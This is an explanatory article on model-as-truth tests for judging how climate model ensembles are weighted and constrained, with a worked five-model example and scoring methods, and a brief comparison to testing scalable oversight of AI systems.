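# Model-as-truth tests: checking ensemble and oversight methods when the real answer is unavailable

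## Testing a prediction method before the answer is known

A model-as-truth test checks a prediction method when the real outcome is unavailable. The experimenter treats one simulation from a computer model as reality. The method receives the early part of that simulation in place of real observations and predicts the rest. The experimenter then scores the prediction against the rest of the simulation. Climate scientists use such tests, often called "perfect model tests", to judge ways of combining many climate models into one projection. Researchers who study how people can supervise artificial intelligence use similar designs because they also often lack a right answer to compare with.

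Weather forecasters have less need of model-as-truth tests because they learn within days whether a forecast was right. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, contrast this with long-range climate projections, which can't be checked promptly because they cover decades to centuries. Seasonal forecasters fall in between. They can run today's system on past seasons as if the outcome were still unknown, and Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, writes that these "hindcasts" usually cover 20 to 40 years. A projection of rainfall in 2090 has no comparable hindcasts to test it against, yet an engineer who sizes a reservoir today has to use it today. Scientists do sometimes check old projections, but Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, observe that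 these checks have come decades late, when newer models had long since replaced the ones that made the projections.

### Ensembles of opportunity

Climate scientists usually use an ensemble, a collection of model runs that address the same question. Some ensembles repeat one model from slightly different starting states, so the runs differ only through internal variability, the chaotic fluctuations of the climate system. Others vary the uncertain settings inside one model. The ensembles most relevant here combine different models from different institutions.

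The main source of these is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, which coordinates standard experiments and archives the results. Its generations are numbered, as in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Katzenberger and colleagues count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes.

That collection holds whatever the modelling centres had the money and interest to contribute, not a designed sample, so climate scientists call it an "ensemble of opportunity". Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) consider that name optimistic in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. Most centres submit only their best model, so the archive is a set of careful best guesses and may leave large parts of the plausible range empty.

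An ensemble's results can depend on which models happened to take part. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, give an example from CMIP3. The spread of projected temperatures in 2100 was narrower for a high-emission scenario than for two lower-emission ones, although uncertainty should grow with warming. This happened because fewer models had run the high-emission scenario.

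Many of the models are also related. One German model appears in a high-resolution and a low-resolution version, and a British and a Canadian model share a component, McICA, that calculates how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere. If a common component is wrong, the models that contain it will share the error, and agreement within the ensemble cannot reveal it.

### Weighting and constraining

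The simplest way to use an ensemble is to take an equally weighted average of its models. Many researchers suspect they can do better. They may give more weight to models that reproduce the observed climate well, give less weight to near-duplicates, or drop some models altogether. Other methods scale the models' simulated responses to match the warming that has already happened. All of these are constraint methods, which use observations to shift, narrow or reweight an ensemble's projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relied on such constraints for the best estimates of future climate in its Sixth Assessment Report.

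A model can simulate today's climate well and still be no guide to the future. Knutti and colleagues found only a weak relation between how well the CMIP3 models simulated present temperatures and how much warming they projected. In most places on land, the simulated present temperature explained less than a fifth of the differences between the models' projections.

Weighting can also make forecasts worse. Weigel reports an experiment with two seasonal forecasting systems in which weights based on 40 years of hindcasts improved on a plain average. Weights based on less than 20 years did worse than the plain average because they were too noisy, and long-range climate projection has far less data than that to train on.

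O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, describe an earlier comparison in which research groups applied six constraint methods to the same European regions, with the same baselines and projection periods. The central estimates were fairly similar, but the uncertainty ranges differed substantially. A planner preparing for the bad end of the range would want to know which method to believe, but there are no observations of the middle of this century yet to test them against.

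### Supervising answers that the supervisor cannot check

People who supervise capable AI systems face a similar problem. Suppose someone asks a system for a proof in a branch of mathematics they never studied, or for ten thousand lines of code. They can read the answer but can't tell whether it is right. They might ask another AI system for a second opinion, but if both systems learned from similar material, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, which is another case of shared error.

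Researchers have proposed scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let people reliably supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. In some, an AI critic points out flaws in an answer, and in others, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. It is hard to tell whether any of these methods works because nobody has an answer key for the tasks that matter most, which is also why people want the methods.

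The climate scientist can, in principle, check a projection for 2090 by waiting until then, but waiting may not help the supervisor, who could already have the correct proof and not recognise it.

### The common design

When the right answer is unavailable, both fields test a method on cases whose answer they know. The experimenter hides the known answer, runs the method, then scores the result against it. Whatever is used in place of the unavailable right answer is called the stand-in truth.

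In the climate version, a model run stands in for the truth. In the usual procedure, as Abramowitz and colleagues describe it, the researcher removes one model from the ensemble and treats its simulated past as the observational record, called pseudo-observations. The researcher then weights or selects the remaining models to fit these data, using only the historical period, and compares the resulting projection with the removed model's simulation of the 21st century. The researcher repeats this leave-one-model-out test with every model as the truth, then checks whether the weighted ensemble performed better overall than the original one.

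O'Reilly and colleagues took 125 CMIP6 simulations, removed their names, cut each one off at 2014 and posted the files online. Five groups each used the files in place of real observations to constrain their own projections. The organisers then compared those projections with the withheld temperature and rainfall for 2041–2060.

In the AI version, the experimenter picks questions for which they have a reference answer, called the pseudo-ground truth, and hides that answer from the supervisor. The supervisor works with the AI system, with or without the oversight method being tested, and the experimenter grades the outcome. In one form, called sandwiching, the supervisors are non-experts who know less than the model. Experts grade the result afterwards, or it is checked against known answers.

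The CMIP6 climate models' simulations of the past stop at 2014, so later observations are new to that generation of models, and Watson-Parris and colleagues propose to reserve them as a test set. They also tested how much this extra decade could improve estimates of warming by 2050. Nobody knows the Earth's 2050 temperature, so they took a run of the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM as the truth and fitted a much simpler climate model to its temperature record. With the record up to 2014, the simple model's estimates of warming by 2050 were spread over almost one degree. Adding 2015–2025 cut the variance by about half and moved the estimate onto the Norwegian model's true response. The test used one model and one global number, and the researchers caution that regional changes will be harder to estimate.

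Researchers now also use this design to test machine-learning methods. *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations* (2026) holds out the climate model MPI-ESM1-2-LR and compares its simulated warming up to 2100 with the output of a generative machine-learning emulator and with the sixteen remaining CMIP6 models.

Hiding one model's future can still leave information about the real climate in the training data. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes another emulator, a fast statistical imitation of climate models. Its developers tested it by leaving out one family of related models at a time, but they kept a reconstruction of the observed climate in the training data throughout. They therefore say the test measures how well the emulator performs on an unfamiliar model family, "not how well it would predict a withheld real world".

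### Two readings of an ensemble

A method that predicts a held-out model well is useful only if the Earth resembles that model in the relevant ways. Judging whether it does requires an assumption about how the models are distributed around the truth.

Climate scientists use "truth plus error" for the reading in which each model's result is the truth plus a random error. The models then scatter around the truth, like repeated measurements of a table, and their average gets closer to it as more models are added. In the other reading, the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, so it is no more likely than any of them to be near the middle. Statisticians would call the Earth and the models exchangeable, which means that nothing in the statistics would distinguish the Earth if the labels were shuffled.

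Nineteen CMIP3 models gave values from 2.1 to 4.4 °C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If each model is equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the truth should lie between the sixth and fourteenth values in the sorted list, just as nineteen coin tosses rarely give fewer than six heads or fewer than six tails. James Annan, in the blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), gives the resulting 90% interval as 2.7 to 3.4 °C and calls it absurd.

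Suppose instead that the Earth is a twentieth draw. Its value is then equally likely to take any of the twenty places in the sorted list, so it has a 5% chance of falling below all the models and a 5% chance of falling above them all. The 90% interval is therefore the models' full range, 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Annan finds this reasonable, with the reservation that the ends of the interval depend only on the outermost models.

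The two readings also disagree about what more models would buy. Knutti and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.69 °C for the sensitivities in CMIP3. If the values follow a bell curve around 3.2 °C with that spread, the 95% intervals for the true sensitivity come out like this:

| Reading | 19 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth plus error | 3.2 ± 0.3 °C | 3.2 ± 0.1 °C |
| Same distribution | 3.2 ± 1.5 °C | 3.2 ± 1.4 °C |

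Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, give the same ± 0.3 °C for nineteen models. They point out that if the truth-plus-error assumption were correct, scientists could learn the future climate to any precision they liked by building more models of the same quality, without any new understanding.

Climate models tend to be too warm or too cold in the same places, so averaging them removes only part of their error. Knutti and colleagues found that, for present-day temperature, the error of the average fell at first but levelled off at more than half its starting value, with little further gain after about ten models. If the models' errors were independent, the error of the average would keep shrinking towards zero, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models.

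Under the same-distribution reading, some correlation between models' errors is expected. Any two models' errors are measured against the same Earth, so if the Earth is off-centre, both errors include that offset. Abramowitz and colleagues cite 0.5 as the expected correlation between the errors of independent models on this reading. Annan and Hargreaves also tested the reading by ranking the observations of temperature, rainfall and air pressure among the CMIP3 models' values. If the reading were right, the ranks would be spread evenly. They were nearly even, with a slight excess in the middle, which suggests that the ensemble was if anything a little too wide. Annan cautions that this result is not direct evidence about the quality of predictions for the future.

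Researchers have not fully settled on either reading. In *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Assessing and Combining Multi Model Climate Projections*, produced by an IPCC expert meeting, Knutti, Abramowitz and colleagues (2010) found that both were common in the literature and noted that researchers rarely say how their choice relates to the way the ensemble came about.

Leave-one-model-out testing, however, depends on the same-distribution reading. In CMIP3, a removed model's sensitivity typically lies about 0.7 °C from the average of the other eighteen. If the Earth is another draw from the same distribution, its sensitivity should lie about as far from the models' average, and the test gives a fair estimate of the average's error. If truth plus error holds, the Earth's sensitivity should lie only about 0.16 °C away, and the test would exaggerate the error more than fourfold.

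More worryingly, the assumption can also fail when the models share an error. The Earth may then lie further from the models than they lie from each other, in which case the test overstates the method's skill. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore treat success in these tests as "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for skill in the real world. O'Reilly and colleagues add that simple leave-one-out tests can hardly reveal a seriously overconfident projection, one whose stated range is too narrow for its errors, because the held-out model comes from the same ensemble as the rest. They made their own test harder by drawing the pseudo-observations from CMIP6 while the methods used CMIP5 models, which they call an "imperfect model" test.

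### The other "perfect model"

The phrase "perfect model" has a second meaning in climate science that is easily confused with the one above. To find out how far ahead the climate is predictable at all, researchers often start one model many times from almost identical states and watch the runs diverge. *Demo of Perfect Model Predictability Functions*, from the documentation of climpred, a software package for such studies, gives an example using a German climate model, with ten twenty-year runs from each of twelve starting points. The user scores the runs against one another or against their average, without using any observations.

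Here too a model run stands in for reality, but it comes from the same model that makes the prediction. The forecaster therefore has a perfect model of the world and lacks only its exact starting state. The test shows how far ahead knowledge of the starting state improves a prediction, for example how many years ahead for sea surface temperature in the North Atlantic. In a leave-one-model-out test, the held-out model has different physics from the models that predict it, so the researcher learns how well a weighting or constraint method handles that difference. Watson-Parris and colleagues use the phrase in this second sense when they ask machine-learning models to predict the future of existing climate models from historical data alone. Because the phrase has both meanings, "model-as-truth test" is the less ambiguous name.

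## Running a leave-one-model-out test step by step

The steps below describe a leave-one-model-out test of a method that weights models. They follow the procedure in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020), which used 33 CMIP6 models.

1. Pick one model as the truth and take all its runs out of the ensemble. If a second run of the same model stayed in, the method could find it and copy its future.
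2. Give the method the removed model's historical period and nothing later. Brunner and colleagues used 1980–2014.
3. Measure how far each remaining model lies from these pseudo-observations, and turn the distances into weights.
4. Combine the remaining models' futures, using the weights, into a best estimate and a range.
5. Uncover the removed model's future and score the prediction against it. Score the unweighted ensemble against the same future.
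6. Put the model back and start another round with the next one, until every model has been the truth once.
7. Report the average score, how much the rounds differ, and the worst rounds.

If the removed model has several runs, Brunner and colleagues compute the distances for each run and average them. They then score the prediction against each run's future and average the scores.

A good fit in step 3 is only weak evidence of a good result in step 5. In a blog post on model-as-truth experiments, Herger draws a calibrated ensemble that follows the truth closely during the fitting period and drifts away soon afterwards. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the test keeps the future hidden during fitting in order to detect it.

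Methods that learn from data take more work because the researcher has to retrain them in every round. *GCMagicc v1* sorted 32 CMIP6 models into 13 families and retrained a reduced version of its emulator once per family, each time keeping the family's historical runs in the training data and leaving out all its runs of future scenarios. After allowing for the errors the emulator made in these rounds, the paper found that it could not give narrower ranges for the end of the century than the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report.

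### From distance to weight

For step 3, Brunner and colleagues use a rule from Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Before normalisation, a model's performance weight is

w = exp(−(D/s)²)

where D is the model's distance from the pseudo-observations and s is a constant that sets the strength of the weighting. A model that matches the pseudo-observations exactly has a weight of 1. At a distance of s the weight is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02. The researcher then divides every weight by the total, so that they add up to one. With a very large s all models count almost equally, and with a very small s one or two models decide everything. Researchers often choose s with a model-as-truth test of its own. The full rule also lowers the weight of near-duplicate models, which the example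 below leaves out.

### Five models, five rounds

Here are five invented models. Each has a warming trend over the historical period and a total warming by the end of the century.

| Model | Past trend (°C per decade) | Future warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| D | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| F | 0.17 | 4.0 |

The distance between two models is simply the difference between their past trends, and s is 0.05 °C per decade.

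If model D is the truth, the true past trend is 0.24, and models A, B, C and F lie at distances of 0.09, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.07 from it. The formula gives them weights of 0.04, 0.24, 0.53 and 0.14. Dividing each weight by the total gives model C 56% of the weight, B 25%, F 15% and A 4%. The weighted average of their future warming is 3.35 °C, whereas the plain average is 3.23 °C. Model D warms by 4.2 °C, so weighting has moved the estimate in the right direction, but only a little. The estimate could not have reached 4.2 °C, because a weighted average cannot leave the range of the remaining models, the hottest of which warms by 4.0 °C. O'Reilly and colleagues note the same limit for the weighting method in their comparison.

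The other rounds work the same way:

| Truth | Actual warming | Equal weights | Weighted | Error, equal weights | Error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.650 | 3.535 | 1.150 | 1.035 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.525 | 3.450 | 0.525 | 0.450 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.425 | 3.469 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| D | 4.2 | 3.225 | 3.352 | 0.975 | 0.848 |
| F | 4.0 | 3.275 | 3.008 | 0.725 | 0.992 |

Weighting helps when A, B or D is treated as the truth and hurts when C or F is. The harm for C is tiny. The plain average happened to be almost exactly right in that case, so nearly any change would have made it worse.

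Researchers usually summarize the five errors with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The RMSE is 0.784 °C with equal weights and 0.772 °C with weighting, an improvement of about 1.5%.

The gain is so small because of model F. Among the other four models, a faster past trend always goes with a hotter future, and the method relies on that pattern. F breaks the pattern, with a modest past trend and a hot future. When F is the truth, the method gives 95% of the weight to A, B and C because their past trends are similar to F's 0.17, but none of them warms by more than 3.4 °C. Model D is the only one with a future like F's, and it gets just 5% of the weight because its past trend is too steep.

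F can also make the estimate worse when another model is the truth. When A is the truth, F has the closest past trend and receives 44% of the weight, which pulls the estimate up towards 4.0 °C, although A warms by only 2.5 °C. If the ensemble contained only A, B, C and D, the same rule would cut the RMSE from 0.83 to 0.60 °C. But dropping F because the method fails on it biases the test in the method's favour. The real climate might behave like F, and researchers could not tell this from the historical record alone. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two models can behave alike in today's climate, for instance because their developers compared them with the same observations, and still differ greatly in climate sensitivity.

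Brunner and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they used older CMIP5 models as the truth. With MIROC-ESM as the source of pseudo-observations, the weighting lowered the projection, but MIROC-ESM went on to warm more than the unweighted average. This was the weighting's worst result in their test for end-of-century warming under high emissions.

### Scoring the range as well as the best estimate

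RMSE measures only the error of the best estimate. A forecaster who says "3.0 °C, give or take 0.2" and one who says "3.0 °C, give or take 1.5" get the same RMSE, although a planner would act on the two forecasts differently. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a machine-learning weather model, makes the same objection to scores based on the ensemble average. Squaring also gives the largest errors most of the influence. In the example, the average absolute error hardly changes, from 0.680 to 0.679 °C.

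Some researchers report the correlation between the predicted and true futures, which is an even weaker test because, as Knutti and colleagues warn, it ignores any constant bias. A method whose predictions were exactly one degree too hot in every round would still have a correlation of 1.

#### The spread/error ratio

This measure shows whether the stated uncertainty is about the right size. The researcher averages the variance of the predicted futures over all rounds, takes the square root and divides by the RMSE. A ratio below one means the predictions are overconfident, and a ratio above one means they are underconfident.

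In the example, the ratio is 0.89 with equal weights and 0.80 with weighting, so weighting narrowed the range by more than it reduced the error. For the weighted figure, each variance is divided by one minus the sum of the squared weights, the weighted counterpart of the usual small-sample correction.

Any five models would have given the same figure of 0.89. With one run from each of N models, and every model taking a turn as the truth, the average squared error of the plain average is always N/(N−1) times the ensemble's variance, while the average variance of the reduced ensembles equals that of the full one. The ratio of spread to error is therefore √((N−1)/N), which is 0.89 for five models and 0.98 for thirty. This is why, as O'Reilly and colleagues remark, simple leave-one-out tests can hardly reveal serious overconfidence. For the unweighted ensemble, the ratio carries no information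 about the real world and is useful mainly as a baseline for seeing how the weighting changed the ratio.

An average over rounds can also hide a poor match between spread and error in individual rounds. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examines whether an ensemble's spread is larger when a larger error is expected. In a leave-one-out test of an unweighted ensemble, the spread is smaller when the error is larger, because removing an extreme model narrows the remaining ensemble. In the example, the spread is smallest when A is the truth and the error is largest, and widest when C is the truth and the error is almost zero.

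A simpler check is to count how often the truth falls inside the stated range. Knutti and colleagues expect about 90% of the truths to lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the weighted prediction. The count doesn't measure how far outside the range the other truths fall, and five rounds are far too few for this check.

#### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the quality of the best estimate and the range together. A probabilistic prediction can be drawn as a curve that gives, for each temperature, the probability that the warming will stay below it. The curve for the known outcome is zero below the true value and one above it. The CRPS is the squared difference between the two curves, added up over all temperatures. It has the same units as the prediction, and lower is better.

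For an ensemble of N equally weighted members there is an easier way to compute it, which *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) gives in a paper on another machine-learning forecast model:

CRPS = (average distance from a member to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

With B as the truth, models A, C, D and F miss its 3.0 °C by 0.5, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.0 °C, an average of 0.775 °C. The average distance between pairs of these four models is 0.7125 °C, counting each model's zero distance from itself. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average distance, or 0.775 − 0.356 = 0.419 °C.

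Without the second term, a forecaster's best strategy would be to put all the members on a single value, however uncertain that value was. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS equals its absolute error. For a weighted ensemble, both averages use the weights.

The skill score (CRPSS) compares the method's CRPS with that of the unweighted ensemble. It is one minus the ratio of the first to the second, so +10% means the method reduced the CRPS by a tenth, and a negative value means it made the prediction worse.

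| Truth | CRPS, equal weights (°C) | CRPS, weighted (°C) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.888 | 0.790 | +11% |
| B | 0.419 | 0.370 | +12% |
| C | 0.294 | 0.271 | +8% |
| D | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0% |
| F | 0.481 | 0.777 | −61% |
| Average CRPS | 0.550 | 0.576 | −5% |

The weighting made the predictions worse by this measure, even though it improved the RMSE. The two scores also differ in individual rounds. For C, the best estimate became slightly worse, but the prediction as a whole improved because weight moved from the distant model A to C's close neighbour B. For D, the best estimate improved, but the range narrowed around a value that was still much too low, so the CRPS did not change. For F, the prediction became less accurate and more certain, and the loss in this round outweighs the gains in the others.

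The CRPS is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a change came from the best estimate or from the range. Researchers therefore report it alongside the RMSE and the spread/error ratio. O'Reilly and colleagues also found in their own results that the skill score tends to be higher where the unweighted ensemble was poor. A method that improves a poor ensemble can therefore have a high skill score and still predict less accurately than a method that started from a good one.

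### Averages and worst cases

The five skill scores have a median of +8% but a mean of −6%, so reporting only the median would make the method look successful.

Brunner and colleagues report the median change in skill along with the 5th and 25th percentiles, and they preferred settings that kept the low end from falling far below zero. In their test with 27 CMIP5 models as the truth, median skill rose by about 12 to 22%, depending on the period and the emission scenario. Weighting made the projection worse in about 15% of cases, by at most about 25%. These results are much more reassuring than the invented ones above, but if the Earth is as likely to be a bad case as the models were, a user still has roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting a worse projection from weighting.

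The largest gains also deserve some suspicion. In the same test, they often came when the model treated as the truth was far from the ensemble's average, because a model that differs greatly from the others in the past often continues to differ in the future. Brunner and colleagues expect the real climate to lie closer to the average, partly because modelling centres use observations to develop and tune their models. A researcher who adjusts a method to get the highest mean gain may therefore choose settings that suit these unusual cases.

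Even when the same model serves as the truth, whether weighting helps can depend on the emission scenario and the period being predicted. With the French model IPSL-CM5A-LR as the truth, weighting improved the prediction under one emission scenario and worsened it under the other. With the Australian model CSIRO-Mk3-6-0 as the truth, whether weighting helped differed between the middle and the end of the century.

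The result also depends on which models are in the test, and O'Reilly and colleagues estimated how much by bootstrapping. They drew 125 cases at random from their 125 pairs of prediction and truth, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. They did this 1,000 times and took the range that contained 95% of the results. In the five-model example, the dependence is clear without bootstrapping, because removing F alone changes the gain in RMSE from 1.5% to 28%.

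### What the method has to beat

A score means little without a baseline. For a weighting method, the proper baseline is the same set of models with equal weights, because then only the weights differ. A typical single model is too easy to beat, because the squared error of an ensemble's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. When A is the truth, for example, the other four models have squared errors of 0.25, 0.81, 2.89 and 2.25, which average 1.55, while the squared error of their plain average is 1.32. The difference equals the variance of the four models. A weighted average also benefits from averaging, so a method that beats a typical single model may do so only because it averages.

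Methods that select a subset of models need a further comparison. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest either the full ensemble or a random subset of the same size. Comparing against the full ensemble shows whether selection is worthwhile. The random subset shows whether the selection rule does better than chance; its size must match because an average over any five models behaves differently from an average over forty.

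In *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) used random subsets as a baseline for comparing selection rules against observations of the recent climate. They had 81 CMIP5 runs and drew 100 random subsets of each size. One rule took the runs that individually matched the observations best. The average of those runs sometimes did worse than a typical random subset, because closely related runs ranked high together and their regional errors did not cancel. A comparison with the single best run would not have revealed this. A second rule, which searched for the combination with the best average, beat the random subsets at every size, but this was guaranteed because it was tested on the data it was fitted to. To find out whether such an advantage lasts, the rule has to be tested on future data withheld from it.

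The CRPS needs an adjustment when the ensembles differ in size. If the members and the truth all come from the same distribution, a small ensemble and a large one are equally good. But the expected score for N members is proportional to 1 + 1/N, so an ensemble of five looks 14% worse than one of twenty only because it is smaller. The fair CRPS corrects this by leaving each member's zero distance from itself out of the average distance between members. For B in the example, this lowers the score from 0.419 to 0.300 °C. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair CRPS to compare forecasting products with different numbers of members.

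*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains that the unadjusted score rewards overconfident forecasts when the ensemble is small, but that the fair score, which adjusts for this, is valid only if the members are independent draws from one distribution. Climate models that share code meet this condition only roughly. *AIFS-CRPS* points out that if all members but one match the truth exactly, the fair score is a perfect zero, no matter how far off the last member is.

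"Equal weights" can mean several things. Herger and colleagues compared three versions for the recent climate. The first averaged all 81 runs, which they consider bad practice because models with many runs count more. The second averaged the runs of each model and then averaged the 38 models, and the third used one run per institute. The average of all 81 runs very often had the lowest error and the one-per-institute average the highest. They suspect that the archive contains more copies of the better models, so counting every run already favours good performance. A selection method could therefore look better or worse depending on which of these averages it is compared with. For their model-as-truth test, they used one run from each of 21 institutes and compared each selected subset with the average of the 20 runs that remained after one was set aside as the truth.

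## Choosing which models may stand in for reality

In the five-model example, each model took a turn as the truth, as if all were equally fair substitutes for the real climate. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, the test is most informative when the stand-in truth resembles the other models about as much as real observations do, in the quantities that matter to the method and its use. If the stand-in is too similar to one of the other models, the task is easier than it would be with real observations. If it is too different from all of them, the researcher learns how the method performs in a world that is probably not ours. The test should imitate the method's intended use, so a more remote truth doesn't automatically make a better test.

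### What a duplicate does to the score

Suppose the archive contains model D twice, under two names. When D is treated as the truth, the researcher removes D but overlooks the copy. The copy's past trend matches the pseudo-observations exactly, so the copy gets the highest possible weight, and its projection of the future is also exactly right.

| D as the truth | Twin removed | Twin left in |
|---|---|---|
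| Plain average (°C) | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Weighted average (°C) | 3.35 | 3.79 |
| Error, equal weights (°C) | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Error, weighted (°C) | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Reduction in error | 13% | 47% |
| CRPS skill score | 0% | +63% |

The twin receives 51% of the weight. Both columns use the same weighting rule. With real observations, the rule could never do this well by giving a twin so much weight, because no model is a copy of the Earth.

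A twin can also make a failure look smaller. When F is the truth, weighting makes the error 37% larger than the plain average's, but only 24% larger if the ensemble contains a twin of F.

Repeat runs of one model are the most obvious duplicates, but internal variability keeps them from matching exactly. How much they distort the test depends on what the method compares. Brunner and colleagues found that warming trends differed about as much between runs of one model as between different models, so a method that used only the trend would often miss a repeat run. Maps of average temperature and air pressure identify a model much more reliably. On those maps, two versions of the Canadian model CanESM5 were practically indistinguishable.

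### Comparing the distances

A researcher can check the condition by treating the observations as one more model and measuring the distances between all of them. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti did this in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (2017), using about forty CMIP5 models for a climate assessment of the United States. They compared maps of twelve quantities over North America, including seasonal rainfall and the temperature of the coldest night. For each quantity, they calculated the root-mean-square difference between every pair of maps, then divided it by the average across pairs of models so that they could add quantities with different units. The result is a square table of distances, with one row for each model and one for the observations.

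The same check works on the five-model example. Suppose that the observed past trend is 0.22 °C per decade. The distances, in °C per decade, are then:

| Treated as the truth | Distance to the nearest model | Average distance to the models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| Observations | 0.02 | 0.040 |

A and C are reasonable stand-ins by this measure. D is more isolated than the real climate, while B and F each have a neighbour closer than any model is to the observations. If the ensemble had included an identical copy of D, D's row would have contained a zero, which should alert the researcher.

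The observations are uncertain too, and Abramowitz and colleagues point out that the same table can include several observational datasets to show how far apart they are. The check also covers only the past, since nobody can measure how far the models' projections are from the Earth's actual future.

### Removing repeat runs and relatives

Other runs of the model that serves as the truth are easy to remove. Near relatives are harder, because someone has to decide what counts as near. In each round, Sanderson and colleagues exclude any model that is closer to the one serving as the truth than the best model is to the real observations. With these near relatives removed, weighting still reduced the error by 9–10% at the best setting.

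This rule can remove the wrong models when the distance is based on very little evidence. In the example, only B and F are closer together than the threshold of 0.02, but they are unrelated and their futures differ by a full degree. If the researcher drops F when B is the truth, weighting reduces the error by 58% instead of 14%, because F was the neighbour that skewed the weighted result. A rule meant to make the test stricter therefore makes the method look much better. This is less likely to happen when the distance combines many quantities, as it did for North America.

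The alternative is to choose models by where their code came from. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a study in which sharing even one component, such as the ocean or the land surface, made two models' results measurably more alike. But modelling centres often don't publish their code or a full account of its origins, so it is hard to trace everything the models share. As a general rule, Abramowitz and colleagues suggest using one model per institution, provided that the researcher also looks for near-copies from different institutions and keeps models from the same institution that really differ.

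Brunner and colleagues found examples of both exceptions in CMIP6. MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L come from the same centre, yet they were far apart and even further from every other model. MPI-ESM1-2-HR had close neighbours from other institutions, AWI-CM-1-1-MR and NESM3, which share its atmospheric component, so a researcher who relied on institution names would miss the link. It was also close to MRI-ESM2-0, which has no obvious connection to it, so a researcher who relied on distances would discard a model that may be similar by coincidence.

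Strict exclusion can also make the test too hard. Models may come to resemble one another because they are all becoming more accurate, and Abramowitz and colleagues warn against eliminating them for this kind of similarity. Some models in such an ensemble would closely resemble the real climate too, but the test would remove every model that closely resembles the stand-in.

### Taking the truth from another generation

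A researcher can also take the truth from an older generation of models, as Brunner and colleagues did with CMIP5, or from a newer one, as O'Reilly and colleagues did with CMIP6. One advantage is that these models were not used to set up the method. Brunner and colleagues had already used the CMIP6 models to choose the strength of their weighting, so a good score on those models would partly reflect that choice.

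Related models are still a problem, because a new model often keeps much of its predecessor's code. For each CMIP5 truth, Brunner and colleagues therefore excluded the CMIP6 models directly related to it. O'Reilly and colleagues kept related models in, partly to compare the five methods on equal terms. Experiments with the Brunner set-up suggested to them that including related models can raise the median skill score by a few percentage points but also make bad rounds more likely. They consider the overall effect small. It is much smaller than in the example with D's twin, where an exact copy joined an ensemble of only four.

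#### Why this can expose overconfidence

In a simple leave-one-out test, the spread/error ratio of an unweighted ensemble depends only on the number of models, so it would be the same even if the whole ensemble were three degrees too cold.

When the truths come from another generation of models, the average squared error of a fixed prediction is the variance of the truths plus the squared difference between their average and the prediction. The ensemble's spread does not automatically grow with that difference.

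Suppose a newer generation has five models with the same spread as A, B, C, D and F, but each warms by 1 °C more. The older models' projections have a standard deviation of 0.70 °C, and their plain average has an RMSE of 1.18 °C against the newer models. The spread/error ratio is 0.59, which indicates serious overconfidence. Without the 1 °C offset, it would be 1.12. A leave-one-out test within either generation gives 0.89, with or without the offset.

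O'Reilly and colleagues' test had an offset of this kind. Of their 125 CMIP6 runs, 87 came from models with climate sensitivity above the CMIP5 range, and the overconfidence they found for temperature appeared mainly in those runs. Most of the CMIP6 runs' future changes still fell within the range of the CMIP5 changes, so the methods' task was not impossible. But we can learn little about the Earth from this result unless the Earth resembles the more sensitive models.

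Testing a CMIP6 ensemble against CMIP5 models is less likely to reveal overconfidence than testing a CMIP5 ensemble against CMIP6 models. Several CMIP6 models warm considerably more than most CMIP5 models, so the range of a CMIP6 ensemble can fairly easily cover many of the CMIP5 models treated as truth.

Changing model generations also introduces other differences. CMIP5 and CMIP6 used slightly different emission scenarios and applied different influences when simulating the past. Some of the error may come from this mismatch rather than from the constraint method. O'Reilly and colleagues regard the mismatch as a partial imitation of the differences between models and the real world, which is reasonable, although nobody knows whether it is the right size. The test would still miss any error common to both generations.

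### Stand-ins that are too extreme

Many of the CMIP6 runs were probably too far from the CMIP5 ensemble to meet the similarity condition. When O'Reilly and colleagues applied the five methods to real observations, the projections changed only modestly, and much less than they had when some of the CMIP6 runs stood in for observations. They conclude that the observed record fits the CMIP5-era ensembles better than many of those runs do. The extreme runs also made the methods look better, because the relative improvement was much larger for the 87 high-sensitivity runs than for the other 38.

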